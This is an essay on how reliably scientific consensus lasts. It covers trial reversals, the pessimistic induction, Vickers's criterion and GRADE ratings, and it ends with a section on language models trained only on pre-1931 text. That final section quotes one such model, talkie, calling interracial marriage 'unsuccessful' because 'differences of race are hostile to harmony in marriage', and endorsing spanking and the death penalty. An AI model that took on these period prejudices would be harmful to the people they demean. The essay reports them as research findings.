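A striking result from a single trial can enter guidelines before anyone repeats it, even though one trial is far from a consensus. *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials* examines 19 intensive care trials, each run at one hospital, that found a treatment saved lives. Larger trials at several hospitals followed most of them and rarely found the same benefit. One of the larger trials found that more patients died under strict control of blood sugar. International guidelines had included recommendations based on the original trials and typically did not revise them for a decade.

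Niven and colleagues looked at intensive care more broadly, in a study summarised in *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery*. They found trials of 158 practices in leading journals. Researchers had tried to reproduce the results for 66 of these practices, and in 56% of those cases (about 37) the effects were inconsistent with the original trial.

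The 56% figure excludes 92 results that nobody had tried to reproduce. The share of all the results that are unreliable could be anywhere from 23%, if all 92 would hold up, to 82%, if none would. A result can also be "inconsistent" without being reversed, since a treatment can work less well than the first trial suggested and still work.

Combining many trials helps only if their data are genuine. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes how Alfirevic and colleagues screened 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews for signs that the data could not be trusted. They thought 95 of the trials should be excluded. Excluding them changed 14 of the reviews, and in six the conclusions or their implications changed in important ways. This is worrying because Cochrane reviews are among the sources that doctors trust most, and Herrera-Perez and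 colleagues used reviews like these to decide which reversals were real.

Counts of reversals also miss any error that nobody has corrected yet. Sensible Medicine's *Errors in Science* gives the example of gardening as a treatment for obesity. A 2023 review credited school gardening with improving children's body mass index, although some of the studies it cited had not measured it and others had found no change. A 2025 review then cited the 2023 one as evidence. Mistakes that one team copies from another do not cancel out the way random mistakes by different teams tend to.

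### Physical constants

Physicists publish their measurements with error bars, so others can check how often they were too confident. If an error bar is supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time, later and more precise measurements should fall outside it about once in twenty cases. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff made this kind of comparison in 1986 for constants such as the speed of light and found that physicists had tended to make their error bars too narrow.

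In these failures, physicists revised a later digit of the speed of light but still believed that the speed was fixed. But if physicists underestimate the errors in their measurements, experts who judge by experience probably underestimate their own errors too.

### Lists of vindicated mavericks

People who think consensus often fails share lists of scientists whose colleagues ridiculed them and later admitted they were right. In Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander checked the first ten names on a popular list and thought two fit that description. One was the physicist Hannes Alfvén, whose ideas about the role of electrically charged gas in space were ignored for about thirty years. The other was the geologist J Harlen Bretz, who argued that a colossal flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington. Other geologists dismissed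 this for decades because they believed that landscapes change slowly, a form of the same uniformitarianism that American geologists used to argue against Wegener.

Alexander gave half a point each to Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, who worked on what became the theory of black holes, and to Ernst Chladni, who argued that meteorites come from space. Chandrasekhar had a powerful opponent in Arthur Eddington, but Niels Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli quietly supported him. Chladni convinced most of his colleagues within about ten years.

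The other six did not fit. Svante Arrhenius nearly failed his doctorate for claiming that dissolved salts split into charged particles, but when he sent the thesis to leading chemists, they competed to work with him. Alexander found no sign of the two decades of opposition that Christian Doppler supposedly faced over the effect named after him, and notes that another scientist confirmed the effect within three years. According to the list itself, nobody ridiculed Crick and Watson.

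That makes three out of ten. The list is roughly alphabetical, so the first ten names should be a fair sample, but a small one, and Alexander relied partly on short online biographies. Bill Beatty, who compiled the list, has published a reply. Even a precise figure would only show how often stories about persecuted geniuses are true, not how often mavericks are right.

Alexander's estimate of the delay is more useful. He thinks recognition took about ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty. By that standard, the delay over ulcers was ordinary and the delay over continental drift was exceptional.

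He also admits that he used to mistake popular accounts for the consensus. In 2016 a news explainer gave him the impression that every sensible psychologist trusted the implicit association test, which is meant to detect unconscious prejudice. By then several large analyses had found that the test had little practical use. Some apparent failures of consensus are cases where journalists didn't report that experts disagreed, as with the ice age scare of the 1970s.

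### The AI proofs of 2026

Mathematicians often have expectations about how unsolved problems will turn out, and in 2026 AI systems tested an unusually large number of those expectations. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

The clearest overturned expectation concerns how fast matrices, which are grids of numbers, can be multiplied. The obvious method for two grids with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. It can't go below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) says that many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, whereas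 OpenAI claims it is 9/4.

In October 2026 the American company OpenAI published an AI proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is possible. Several mathematicians soon re-proved this in their own ways, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, set out the argument for other specialists. In November OpenAI published a second proof, that no method can do better. If one could, it could be used repeatedly to shrink certain networks below a size that another theorem shows they must have. For grids with 1,000 rows, and ignoring constant factors, the gap between the expected answer and the true one is:

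1,000^2.25 ÷ 1,000² = 1,000^0.25 = about 5.6

The hoped-for method would therefore have needed less than a fifth as many operations, and the gap widens as the grids get larger. Still, this was a failed guess rather than an overturned consensus. Everyone in the field knew that nobody had a proof, and "many researchers" may mean far fewer than nearly all of them.

One way to measure how often mathematicians guess wrong is to count counterexamples. Many conjectures are claims about every object of a certain kind, so a single exception refutes them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found 78 counterexamples (21%) among the results on 372 open problems that OpenAI released on 6 October. djbinder found similar shares among the 300 most-discussed problems, where counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the previous decade.

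It doesn't follow that experts were wrong about a fifth of the problems. A mathematician may propose a conjecture because it is the simplest pattern that fits the known cases, or to give colleagues something definite to prove or disprove. Others may doubt it from the start, so a counterexample confirms what they already thought. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports that in July a researcher announced that the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture was also false. We can tell whether such results surprised experts only if someone asked them beforehand what they expected.

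The count can also be too low. The theorem about matrices overturned an expectation by proving the exponent's value rather than by giving a counterexample to a general rule, so a tally of counterexamples could easily leave it out.

Old open problems are also an unrepresentative sample of what mathematicians believe. If a conjecture is true and fairly easy to prove, somebody proves it and it is no longer open. One that has gone unproved for eighty years may be unproved because it is false. OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, so the 78 counterexamples amount to about 2% of its attempts.

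Mathematicians were often more surprised that a problem could be solved than by the solution. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. OpenAI's October results included a proof that a quarter of the strip where these zeros could have been contains none. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction". On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, another AI company, proved the whole hypothesis with the help of its models. This confirmed what most mathematicians had long believed, but the proof came sooner than they had expected.

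Proved theorems have a much better record than guesses. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects examples of mistakes in published proofs and concludes that the theorem usually survives. When David Hilbert's publishers prepared his collected papers, they found so many errors that they hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. She spent three years on this and repaired every paper except one. The essay describes its evidence as anecdotal, but OpenAI's October release fits the pattern. Within four days, the company had repaired 14 of the proofs and withdrawn only three.

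### Which kinds of claim fail most often?

The counts use such different methods that any ranking involves some guesswork. From the least to the most likely to fail, a reasonable one is:

1. Theorems that mathematicians have proved and checked.
2. Facts about the world that scientists have confirmed in several independent ways, such as the movement of the continents.
3. Conjectures that mathematicians believe but have not proved.
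4. Medical practices that doctors have adopted without a good trial.
5. Striking results from a single trial.

The second place has the weakest data behind it, because nobody has counted how often such facts are overturned, though clear cases are hard to think of. Newton's laws of motion are the usual candidate, but engineers still use them, so their replacement by relativity looks more like a revision. The third and fourth places could easily be swapped, because the figures for both come from samples that probably contain too many failures.

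Consensus on ulcers and continental drift failed even though both were questions of fact. Neither consensus view had been well tested. Before the 1980s nobody had tested whether killing bacteria stops ulcers from coming back, and before the 1950s geologists had no good way to measure whether continents had moved.

### What nobody has measured

The best way to avoid the selection effect is to choose the claims first and then check which ones lasted. A researcher could list everything experts agreed on in 1976, using only documents from that year, and then check how much of it experts still believe. Researchers have done something like this in parts of medicine. Thierry Poynard and colleagues asked in 2002 which conclusions from old papers on liver disease were still considered true, and Mark Neuman and colleagues checked in 2014 which recommendations in American cardiology guidelines had survived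 into the next edition. Most of the claims held up in both studies. There seems to be no comparable study of science as a whole.

Such a study would also give the rate a time span, which the counts of reversals lack. Suppose that 1% of consensus claims failed each year. Someone who relied on the consensus for a year would hardly notice. But after 50 years the share that survived would be:

0.99^50 = 0.605

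About two-fifths would have failed. So a historian looking back over a long period and a patient who needs advice this week could reasonably disagree widely about how reliable experts are. The time span also matters for the pessimistic induction, the argument that today's theories are probably false because successful past theories were.

No one knows whether consensus fails less often than it used to. *Errors in Science* states a belief that science has become more rigorous, but says it cannot prove this. More trials and better statistics should help. But better methods also expose more old mistakes, so the number of reversals could rise even as experts become more reliable.

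It isn't clear what would count as a failure of consensus on moral judgements or on classifications such as mental disorders. We can record that most people changed their minds about sterilisation or marriage, but we can call the earlier view a failure only if we assume that the later view is right.

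## Can one tell in advance which consensus will last?

Counts of past failures give at best an average failure rate, but a patient or a judge needs to know whether one particular claim will last. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can pick out the lasting claims, since scientists in every period have been confident about things that turned out to be false. Vickers thinks a layperson can often do it by finding out how many scientists agree and how varied they are.

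### The pessimistic induction

In the 1890s French intellectuals argued about whether science had gone "bankrupt", because its theories kept collapsing. Leo Tolstoy joined in, predicting that later generations would see some of the science of his day as his own saw medieval scholasticism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*. Philosophers usually trace the modern argument, called the pessimistic induction, to Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). In its simplest form it goes:

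1. Many past theories were successful. They explained a wide range of facts and made correct predictions.
2. Most of those successful theories were false.
3. Today's successful theories don't differ from them in any way that matters.
4. So most of today's successful theories are probably false too.

Laudan's list of successful but false theories includes the crystal spheres that supposedly carried the planets, the four humours of ancient medicine, and caloric, a fluid thought to be heat. He thought one could find "half a dozen" such theories for every successful one whose central ideas we still accept, but he gave no count for this ratio. Some theories on the list were not very successful by modern standards, but others were, such as Augustin Fresnel's theory that light is a wave in the aether. It implied that the shadow of a disc should have a bright spot in the middle, and experimenters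 found it. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought the aether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. Laudan also counted geology between 1920 and 1960 as a successful science, although most of its theories assumed that continents do not move.

Laudan's main argument was narrower than the one people now attribute to him. He was disputing other philosophers' claim that the success of science would be a miracle unless its theories were at least close to the truth. The aether is a problem for that claim even if nearly all of today's theories are true.

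Some physicists around 1900 took the argument more literally. They argued that because so many past theories had been abandoned, they should trust only equations and not believe in atoms. Within about ten years, Albert Einstein and Jean Perrin had used the jittering of tiny particles in water to convince most of the doubters that atoms exist. The argument had led these physicists to reject one of the most secure claims in science.

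The philosopher Kyle Stanford put forward a different version in 2006, arguing that scientists regularly fail to think of the theory that will eventually replace theirs, even when the evidence they already have supports it equally well. Charles Darwin, for example, tried to explain heredity by proposing that the body's cells shed tiny particles that collect in eggs and sperm. On Stanford's account, he never considered the kind of explanation that later biologists adopted. If scientists choose the best of the theories they have thought of, and the true one isn't among them, they will choose a false one however carefully they weigh the evidence.

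Neither continental drift nor the bacterial theory of ulcers fits this description very well. Geologists had heard of drift and rejected it, and doctors had considered bacteria and then lost interest. Stanford's argument works better for the details of drift, since nobody in 1930 had thought of rigid plates that include the ocean floor. It also works better for a question like what heat is, which could have any number of unimagined answers, than for whether the continents move, which has only two.

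### Are today's theories any different?

In 2011 Ludwig Fahrbach attacked the third premise of the pessimistic induction. He estimated that scientific output, measured in papers and in scientists, has doubled every 15 to 20 years for three centuries. With a doubling every 20 years, the work done up to 80 years ago is only a small part of the total:

1 ÷ 2⁴ = 1 ÷ 16 = about 6%

Laudan's examples come from that small early part. Fahrbach thinks it would be hard to find even one or two equally successful theories that scientists accepted in the last 50 to 80 years and then gave up.

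The number of papers is a poor measure of how well scientists have tested their theories. Publishing is easier than it used to be, and some researchers split one finding into several papers. Florian Müller adds that later work in a field usually brings smaller gains than the early work did. Some recent consensuses have also failed. In the 1960s American geologists gave up the view that continents don't move, and in the 1990s doctors gave up the view that ulcers have nothing to do with infection. Fahrbach could reply that neither view was as successful as, say, the theory of atoms. That seems true, but then the reason for confidence is the quality of the evidence, not how recent the consensus is.

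Brad Wray objected that someone could have made Fahrbach's argument in 1950 about the theories of the previous 60 years, or in 1890 about the 60 years before that, and would have been wrong both times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that this objection depends on science being equally far from the truth in every period. On that assumption, Einstein's theory of gravity is as likely to be overturned as Aristotle's crystal spheres were, which is hard to believe. But the physicists of 1890 also had much better evidence than Aristotle, and some of their central beliefs were overturned.

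Moti Mizrahi objected in 2013 that Laudan had picked his examples because they suited his argument. Mizrahi collected 124 theories from various sources and drew 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 29 of them (72%), had abandoned 6 and were still debating 5. With only 40 theories, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, but even the low end of that range is more than half.

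Random sampling is an improvement, but this sample can't establish Mizrahi's conclusion. A theory scientists accept today might fail later, as the pessimist predicts. Recent theories have also had less time to fail than old ones. A better sample would consist of theories scientists accepted in, say, 1900, whatever happened to them afterward.

### The base-rate objection

In 2001 Peter Lewis argued that the induction is a statistical mistake. Even if success is a good sign of truth, most successful theories will be false in a period when true theories are rare. Suppose that scientists propose 1,000 theories, of which 20 are true. All the true ones succeed, and so do 5% of the false ones:

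Successful and true: 20

Successful and false: 980 × 0.05 = 49

Share of successful theories that are true: 20 ÷ 69 = 29%

Now suppose that scientists get better at coming up with theories, and 500 of the 1,000 are true. Success is exactly as good a sign as before, but the answer is very different:

500 ÷ (500 + 500 × 0.05) = 500 ÷ 525 = 95%

A long list of successful failures is therefore compatible with success being an excellent sign of truth today.

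The base-rate objection defeats the pessimist's argument, but it doesn't support the optimist's. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender pointed out in 2004 that optimists, who infer that a theory is true from its success, also neglect the base rate. Nobody knows what share of the theories scientists now propose is true, and it isn't clear how to count them. Magnus and Callender concluded that philosophers should stop arguing about science as a whole and look at particular cases.

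*Small-r realism* (2026) reaches a similar view by a different argument. It objects that people who use the pessimistic induction dismiss the evidence for every current theory without examining any of it. It compares scientists to a 20-year-old who can expect to live another 20,319 days and who concludes each morning that this day won't be the last. The conclusion will be right 20,318 times and wrong once. The 20-year-old is certain to be wrong eventually, but it would be silly to expect that every day.

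### Which parts of a theory survive?

Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects are still correct, although the aether he had in mind doesn't exist. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos argue that this is typical, and that the parts of an old theory that produced its successes tend to survive while scientists discard the parts that didn't contribute to them. If so, the history of science is much less discouraging than Laudan's list suggests.

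Stanford replies that this is too easy to say afterwards, because we call some parts of an old theory true when they agree with ours and then credit its successes to those same parts. Psillos answers that one can trace a theory's successes without knowing what will replace it. Einstein, for example, knew that Newton's law of gravity explained most of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, and he made sure his own theory gave nearly the same results where Newton's had worked. But Einstein was already building a replacement. *Small-r realism* is probably right that there is no general way to identify a theory's essential parts when the theory is new.

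In particular cases one can predict better by checking which claims the evidence supports. In 1978 a doctor could see from a trial that a drug that lowers acid healed most ulcers. A careful reader could have noticed at the time that this was good evidence that acid matters but no evidence that it is the only factor. Doctors still accept that acid matters, but they have abandoned the belief that nothing else does.

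### Vickers's criterion

Vickers proposes to skip the evidence itself, because in a large field no single person can master it. A claim will last, he argues, if it meets two conditions:

- At least 95% of the relevant scientists would state it without hedging, and would call it an established scientific fact if asked.
- Those scientists form a large, international community with a substantial diversity of perspectives.

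According to Vickers, scientists have never overturned a claim that met both conditions. *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), the summary of a talk about his book, gives as examples the claims that humans evolved from fish, that the Milky Way is a spiral galaxy and that oxygen atoms are heavier than hydrogen atoms. These are much more modest than Laudan's examples. Someone could accept all three and still expect physicists to replace their deepest theories. A claim that doesn't meet the criterion may also still be true.

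His best evidence comes from cases in which scientists agreed on a claim before they had instruments to observe it directly. They agreed that benzene molecules are hexagonal, that DNA is a double helix and that continents drift, and instruments later confirmed all three. This is a better test than whether scientists still agree, because a community could go on agreeing out of habit. It is less clear how much these cases show about things that no instrument can observe.

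### Were fixed continents a counterexample?

The consensus that continents are fixed looks like an obvious counterexample to Vickers's criterion. Inside Science's *Scientific Consensus Is Almost Never Wrong* (2015) describes a geology course its columnist took at Emory University in the late 1950s. The teachers presented the old account "with all the assurance you get when scientists are positive", and the columnist never heard Wegener's name in the course.

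Vickers argues that the claim met neither condition, and the historical evidence seems to support him. Continental drift had supporters abroad, and the 1978 survey suggests that even American opposition fell short of 95%. The scientists confident in the claim were also concentrated in one country, far from much of the best evidence.

That answer would have helped a student in Atlanta only if she had known to look abroad. Vickers suggests checking conferences and journals, since real disagreement is usually easy to find. The student could have found it in du Toit's 1937 book, but she would first have needed a reason to doubt that her professors spoke for geology as a whole.

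### How strong is a record with no failures?

Nobody surveyed scientists in 1850 or 1920, so historians have to guess what share of them believed something. According to Alai, in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science?*, Vickers holds that whenever a widely accepted claim later fell, at least about 6% of specialists had still disputed it. No historical record could support a figure that precise. A historian who knows how a claim turned out could easily find enough dissenters if it was false, and dismiss the same number as cranks if it was true. Taken literally, the 6% threshold also excludes some true claims, as Vickers's own survey about COVID-19 showed.

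Vickers lists 30 claims or bodies of knowledge that met the criterion long ago and have lasted. Suppose that they were a fair sample of 30 independent claims, and that 5% of such claims eventually fail. The chance of seeing no failures would be:

0.95³⁰ = 0.21

Even if one claim in twenty were eventually overturned, a list this long would have a perfect record about one time in five. The entries are also examples he chose, not a random sample, which makes the record weaker evidence. But some entries contain many separate claims, and his statement covers all of history, not just the list.

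The diversity condition makes the record harder to assess. Almost all physicists in the late nineteenth century believed in the aether. In 1903 Albert Michelson, whose own experiment had failed to detect it, wrote that the chance of anyone supplanting the fundamental laws of physics was "exceedingly remote". Vickers replies that about 99% of those physicists were men, so the community wasn't diverse. This looks like an easy way out, as he admits it may. Women might have changed physics in many ways, but he would need to explain why their absence made physicists believe in the aether.

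A strict diversity condition removes most of the supporting cases along with the awkward ones. If a community with very few women fails the test, hardly any scientific community before the middle of the twentieth century passes it. Most claims that scientists agreed on in 1900 and still accept, such as that the Sun is a star, then can't count towards the perfect record either, which leaves a record of only a few decades.

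The mirror symmetry that Wu's team tested in 1956 is a harder case, because physicists by then formed a large international community and had long taken the rule for granted. Nobody asked them about it in 1955, so we can't tell whether more than 95% would have called it a fact, or whether the question would have made them notice that nobody had tested it for the weak force.

### Why would the criterion work?

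Alai points out that Vickers ultimately defends the criterion by induction, arguing that it will go on working because it has worked so far. The pessimist reasons the same way from a different list of cases. To trust this induction, we would want to know why such broad agreement should go with truth. Vickers answers that scientists win fame by proving each other wrong, so if anyone could still raise a serious doubt, more than 5% of them would be raising it. But he grants that scientists also adopt views because they are popular.

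Alai suggests that scientists may agree on a theory for the good reason that its risky predictions came true. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within one degree of the position Urbain Le Verrier had predicted from Newton's theory. A random guess would come that close about 2 times in 360, or 1 in 180. Alai concludes that the chance of the theory being false was also 1 in 180.

This neglects the base rate again. Suppose, as before, that only 1 theory in 50 is true, and that scientists test 9,000 theories in this way:

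True theories that pass: 180

False theories that pass: 8,820 ÷ 180 = 49

Share of passing theories that are true: 180 ÷ 229 = 79%

That is much better than 1 in 50, but well short of the 99.4% that Alai's figure implies. Alai anticipates the objection and replies that scientists don't choose theories at random, because they have reliable ways of finding true ones. Scientists may have such methods, but the pessimist denies that they do.

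One successful prediction isn't enough. Le Verrier later explained the oddities in Mercury's orbit by predicting another planet, closer to the Sun, but astronomers never found it, because the fault lay in Newton's theory. A long run of risky predictions is much better evidence, as Alai says, because a false theory is unlikely to succeed by luck every time. Even then, he thinks such a run shows only that the theory is partly true. For example, someone who believes that all swans are white will correctly predict the colour of every swan in Italy, but will be wrong about Australia, which has black swans.

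This matters for Vickers's criterion too, since he allows that a claim may need minor adjustments later. He thinks scientists would rarely reach 95% agreement on a claim that was only half true, because they would probably have tested it less thoroughly and would know that. Alai is less sure, and concludes that the criterion guarantees only that some part of the claim will survive, which is a much weaker guarantee for someone who has to act on the whole claim.

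### What makes agreement informative?

Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, asks what best explains the fact that experts agree. They may know something, but they may also share a prejudice, or have been lucky. He thinks knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold:

- **Shared standards.** The experts mean the same thing by their terms and agree on what counts as evidence. Otherwise they may only appear to agree.
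- **Varied evidence.** Several different kinds of evidence support the claim, so no single mistake could account for all of it.
- **Varied people.** The experts differ in background, employer and politics, so a common interest is unlikely to explain their agreement.

The early geneticists failed the first condition when they agreed that "feeble-mindedness" was hereditary, because the label covered people who had little in common. On the second condition, Hawks distinguishes evidence that converges within one research tradition from evidence that fits together across separate fields. By 1970, plate tectonics had this cross-field support from studies of magnetism, earthquakes and fossils from the sea floor.

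These conditions seem more useful than a percentage because they give a reason to treat the agreement as evidence. But they don't guarantee that it will last. The aether had support from studies of both light and electricity, and physicists in several countries shared high standards for testing it.

Oreskes puts more weight on how a community treats criticism. In *Why Trust Science?* (2019) she argues that scientific claims deserve trust because other experts have tried hard to find fault with them, in peer review, at conferences and in later experiments. Diversity helps because people rarely notice the assumptions they share. Gay psychiatrists could not safely criticise the diagnosis of homosexuality, which explains much of what went wrong with it.

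Oreskes doesn't promise that a consensus will last, and she writes that "scientific truths are perishable". Vickers objects that, if so, we don't really know that smoking causes cancer. He is right that nobody should expect scientists to change their minds about that, but Oreskes doesn't deny that we should rely on such claims. A doctor can have excellent reasons to tell a patient to stop smoking without knowing what scientists will believe in 5,000 years. Oreskes and Vickers disagree more about whether any claims deserve to be called permanent than about which ones to act on.

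Criticism is also hard to judge from outside. Supporters of continental drift could publish, but most American geologists paid little attention, so a student who counted the critical articles would have overestimated how seriously geologists took them. An outsider can also make the opposite mistake, because a sound consensus can attract a lot of worthless criticism.

### Does "high certainty" evidence change less?

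Medicine has formal systems for predicting which findings will last. Reviewers who use the most common one, GRADE, rate the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *The impact of maximal fat oxidation intensity exercise*, a review of exercise trials, gives the usual definitions. High certainty means that further research is very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate, while low certainty means that further research is likely to have an important effect on that confidence.

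These ratings are forecasts, so researchers can check them. *Comparison of Changes in High-Quality vs Low-Quality Evidence*, by Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, compared original reviews with their later updates. The odds of a rating changing were about twice as high for low or very low ratings as for moderate or high ones, although the data were compatible with anything from 1.2 to 4.1 times. Whether a rating rose or fell, the estimated treatment effect hardly changed on average.

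In a later study, *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues examined Cochrane reviews updated between 2016 and 2021. They found that high-certainty estimates were stable, but that moderate-certainty estimates may be as likely to change as those with lower ratings. If that is right, patients should focus on whether evidence has the top rating and give little weight to differences among the lower ratings.

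Stability is not quite the same as truth. Suppose that trials with 20,000 patients suggest that a drug cuts deaths by 20%, and a new trial with 1,000 patients finds no benefit at all. If each patient counts equally, the combined estimate becomes:

(20,000 × 20% + 1,000 × 0%) ÷ 21,000 = 19%

The new trial barely moves the estimate because there was so much earlier data. The estimate would move just as little if the earlier trials had all shared a flaw, as Palmer's biopsies did, and the new trial was right.

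The top rating is also rare in some fields. *The Extent of the Use of GRADE in Campbell Systematic Reviews*, by Lian, Wang and colleagues, examined reviews from a network that mostly studies social policy. Most of the reviews did not rate their evidence, and those that did mainly rated it low or very low. People who have to choose policies for schools or prisons would have little evidence to use if they trusted only high-certainty findings.

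### Scoring the five episodes

The table shows how the five episodes score on these signs, based only on what a careful outsider could have found in a library in the year given. The eugenics row scores the factual claim about heredity, because no test could have shown that the state should sterilise people. The last row adds a consensus that has lasted, because a sign is useful only if it distinguishes the consensuses that last from those that fail.

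| Claim and year | Nearly all experts agreed | Varied people | Varied evidence | Shared standards | Passed a direct test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The continents are fixed (1955) | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Infection does not cause ulcers (1975) | Probably | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Eating less fat prevents heart disease (1980) | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| A single gene causes feeble-mindedness (1912) | Probably, among geneticists | No | No | No | No |
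| Homosexuality is a mental disorder (1965) | Probably, among psychiatrists | No | No | No | No |
| Smoking causes lung cancer (1965) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Partly |

Many of these entries are debatable. Smoking gets "partly" in the last column because nobody had run an experiment, but doctors who quit did have a lower risk, as one would expect if smoking was the cause. Fixed continents get "partly" for evidence because the American model of the crust predicted gravity readings very well.

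Strong agreement among experts is a poor guide to whether a consensus will last. Experts on ulcers, heredity and mental illness may each have agreed within their own profession about as firmly as experts on smoking did. Varied evidence and direct tests are better guides, although this could be chance, because smoking is the only consensus in the table that lasted. The aether theory probably had varied evidence behind it in 1880, and it was still overturned.

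Hindsight biases the ulcer row most, because choosing the right claim to score required knowing where the mistake was. Hardly anyone in 1975 would have thought to score the claim that infection does not cause ulcers. People would have scored the claim that acid causes them, which had support from laboratory experiments and surgery, and it would have earned "yes" in most columns.

The other rows are fairer, because people pointed out the same weaknesses before the consensus fell. Olson told the Senate committee in 1977 that more research was needed, Heron attacked the eugenicists' data in 1913, and Hooker published her results in 1957. Geologists abroad defended continental drift throughout.

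But true claims have critics too. In the 1950s Fisher complained that all the evidence on smoking was of one kind, the same objection the table lists for homosexuality and heredity. An outsider who scored smoking in 1957 and trusted Fisher might well have put "no" under varied evidence. Researchers had answered Fisher by the mid-1960s, whereas most psychiatrists had ignored Hooker for the eight years up to 1965.

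## What would an AI trained on an earlier consensus have said?

Language models learn to predict text, and in doing so pick up much of what its writers took for granted. A model built in 1913 would have been trained on Goddard's family trees and Davenport's promises, but not Penrose's survey. Researchers can now approximate such a model by training one only on text written before a chosen date. These historical language models repeat moral views that most people have since rejected. It is less clear how well they would reproduce a mistaken scientific consensus, because no one seems to have published a test of this.

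### How researchers build them

Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 doesn't work reliably, because it has already learned what happened next. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) argues that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight. Their team at the University of Zurich therefore trained Ranke-4B from scratch, in versions with five cutoff dates, according to daily.dev. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, and *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents talkie, the largest of the three models. In the table, parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of one.

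| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| talkie | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

All three are small by current standards. Levine and colleagues planned to follow talkie with a model at the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

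The hardest part is keeping out later text. Library catalogues contain wrong dates, and an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits, but TypewriterLM could still answer questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to publications that the catalogue had dated by the first year of the series, not the year of the volume. talkie has also learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

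Searching for late dates catches some of these leaks but also raises false alarms. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes small models trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. One encyclopedia in the collection seemed to mention 1989, but the scanning software had misread 1289. A text from 1908 mentioned 1968 because it described a loan that would take 60 years to repay.

A newly trained model only continues text, so its builders usually train it further to answer questions. Levine and colleagues started with old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade talkie's answers, and trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They admit that this makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing an answer to contain only words from a passage written before 1913, plus common words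 such as "the". However, Claude Opus wrote their first 1,000 questions.

### Do the cutoffs hold?

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so researchers can measure how "surprised" it is by a description of an event:

Surprise = −log₂(probability) ÷ length in bytes

A byte is roughly one letter. If a model gives a 40-letter description a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰, the surprise is 40 bits ÷ 40 bytes = 1 bit per byte. At a probability of 1 in 2⁶⁰, the surprise is 1.5 bits per byte.

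Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found that surprise rose around each historical model's cutoff but stayed fairly flat for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model.

Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain and date individual events, because an average can hide individual leaks. talkie got 34.5% of the events before its cutoff fully right, and the best version of TypewriterLM got 6.2%. talkie showed some real knowledge of about nine (0.9%) of the 1,025 events after 1930, and gave the right year for none of them. The cutoffs therefore seem to hold fairly well for events, though a low leak rate is weaker evidence when a model also fails on most events from before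 its cutoff. Luo and colleagues add that social values from after the cutoff would be harder to detect.

### What talkie answers on moral questions

In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested talkie on twelve questions from old Gallup polls and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The questions covered married women's paid work, contraception, abortion, premarital sex, same-sex relations, interracial marriage, women in high political office, openly gay teachers, the death penalty, euthanasia, the physical punishment of children, and police permits for buying guns.

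They turned each question into an unfinished sentence that left the verdict and the reason blank. They then drew 25 completions from talkie for each sentence and stored one, giving priority to the side talkie took most often. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took the opposite side on ten of the twelve. Yakura and colleagues print three of talkie's stored answers:

| Topic | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage between a man and woman of different races | "unsuccessful" | "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage" |
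| Spanking a child who misbehaves | "justifiable" | "it prevents him from doing worse" |
| The death penalty for murder | "justifiable" | "murder is a crime so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished" |

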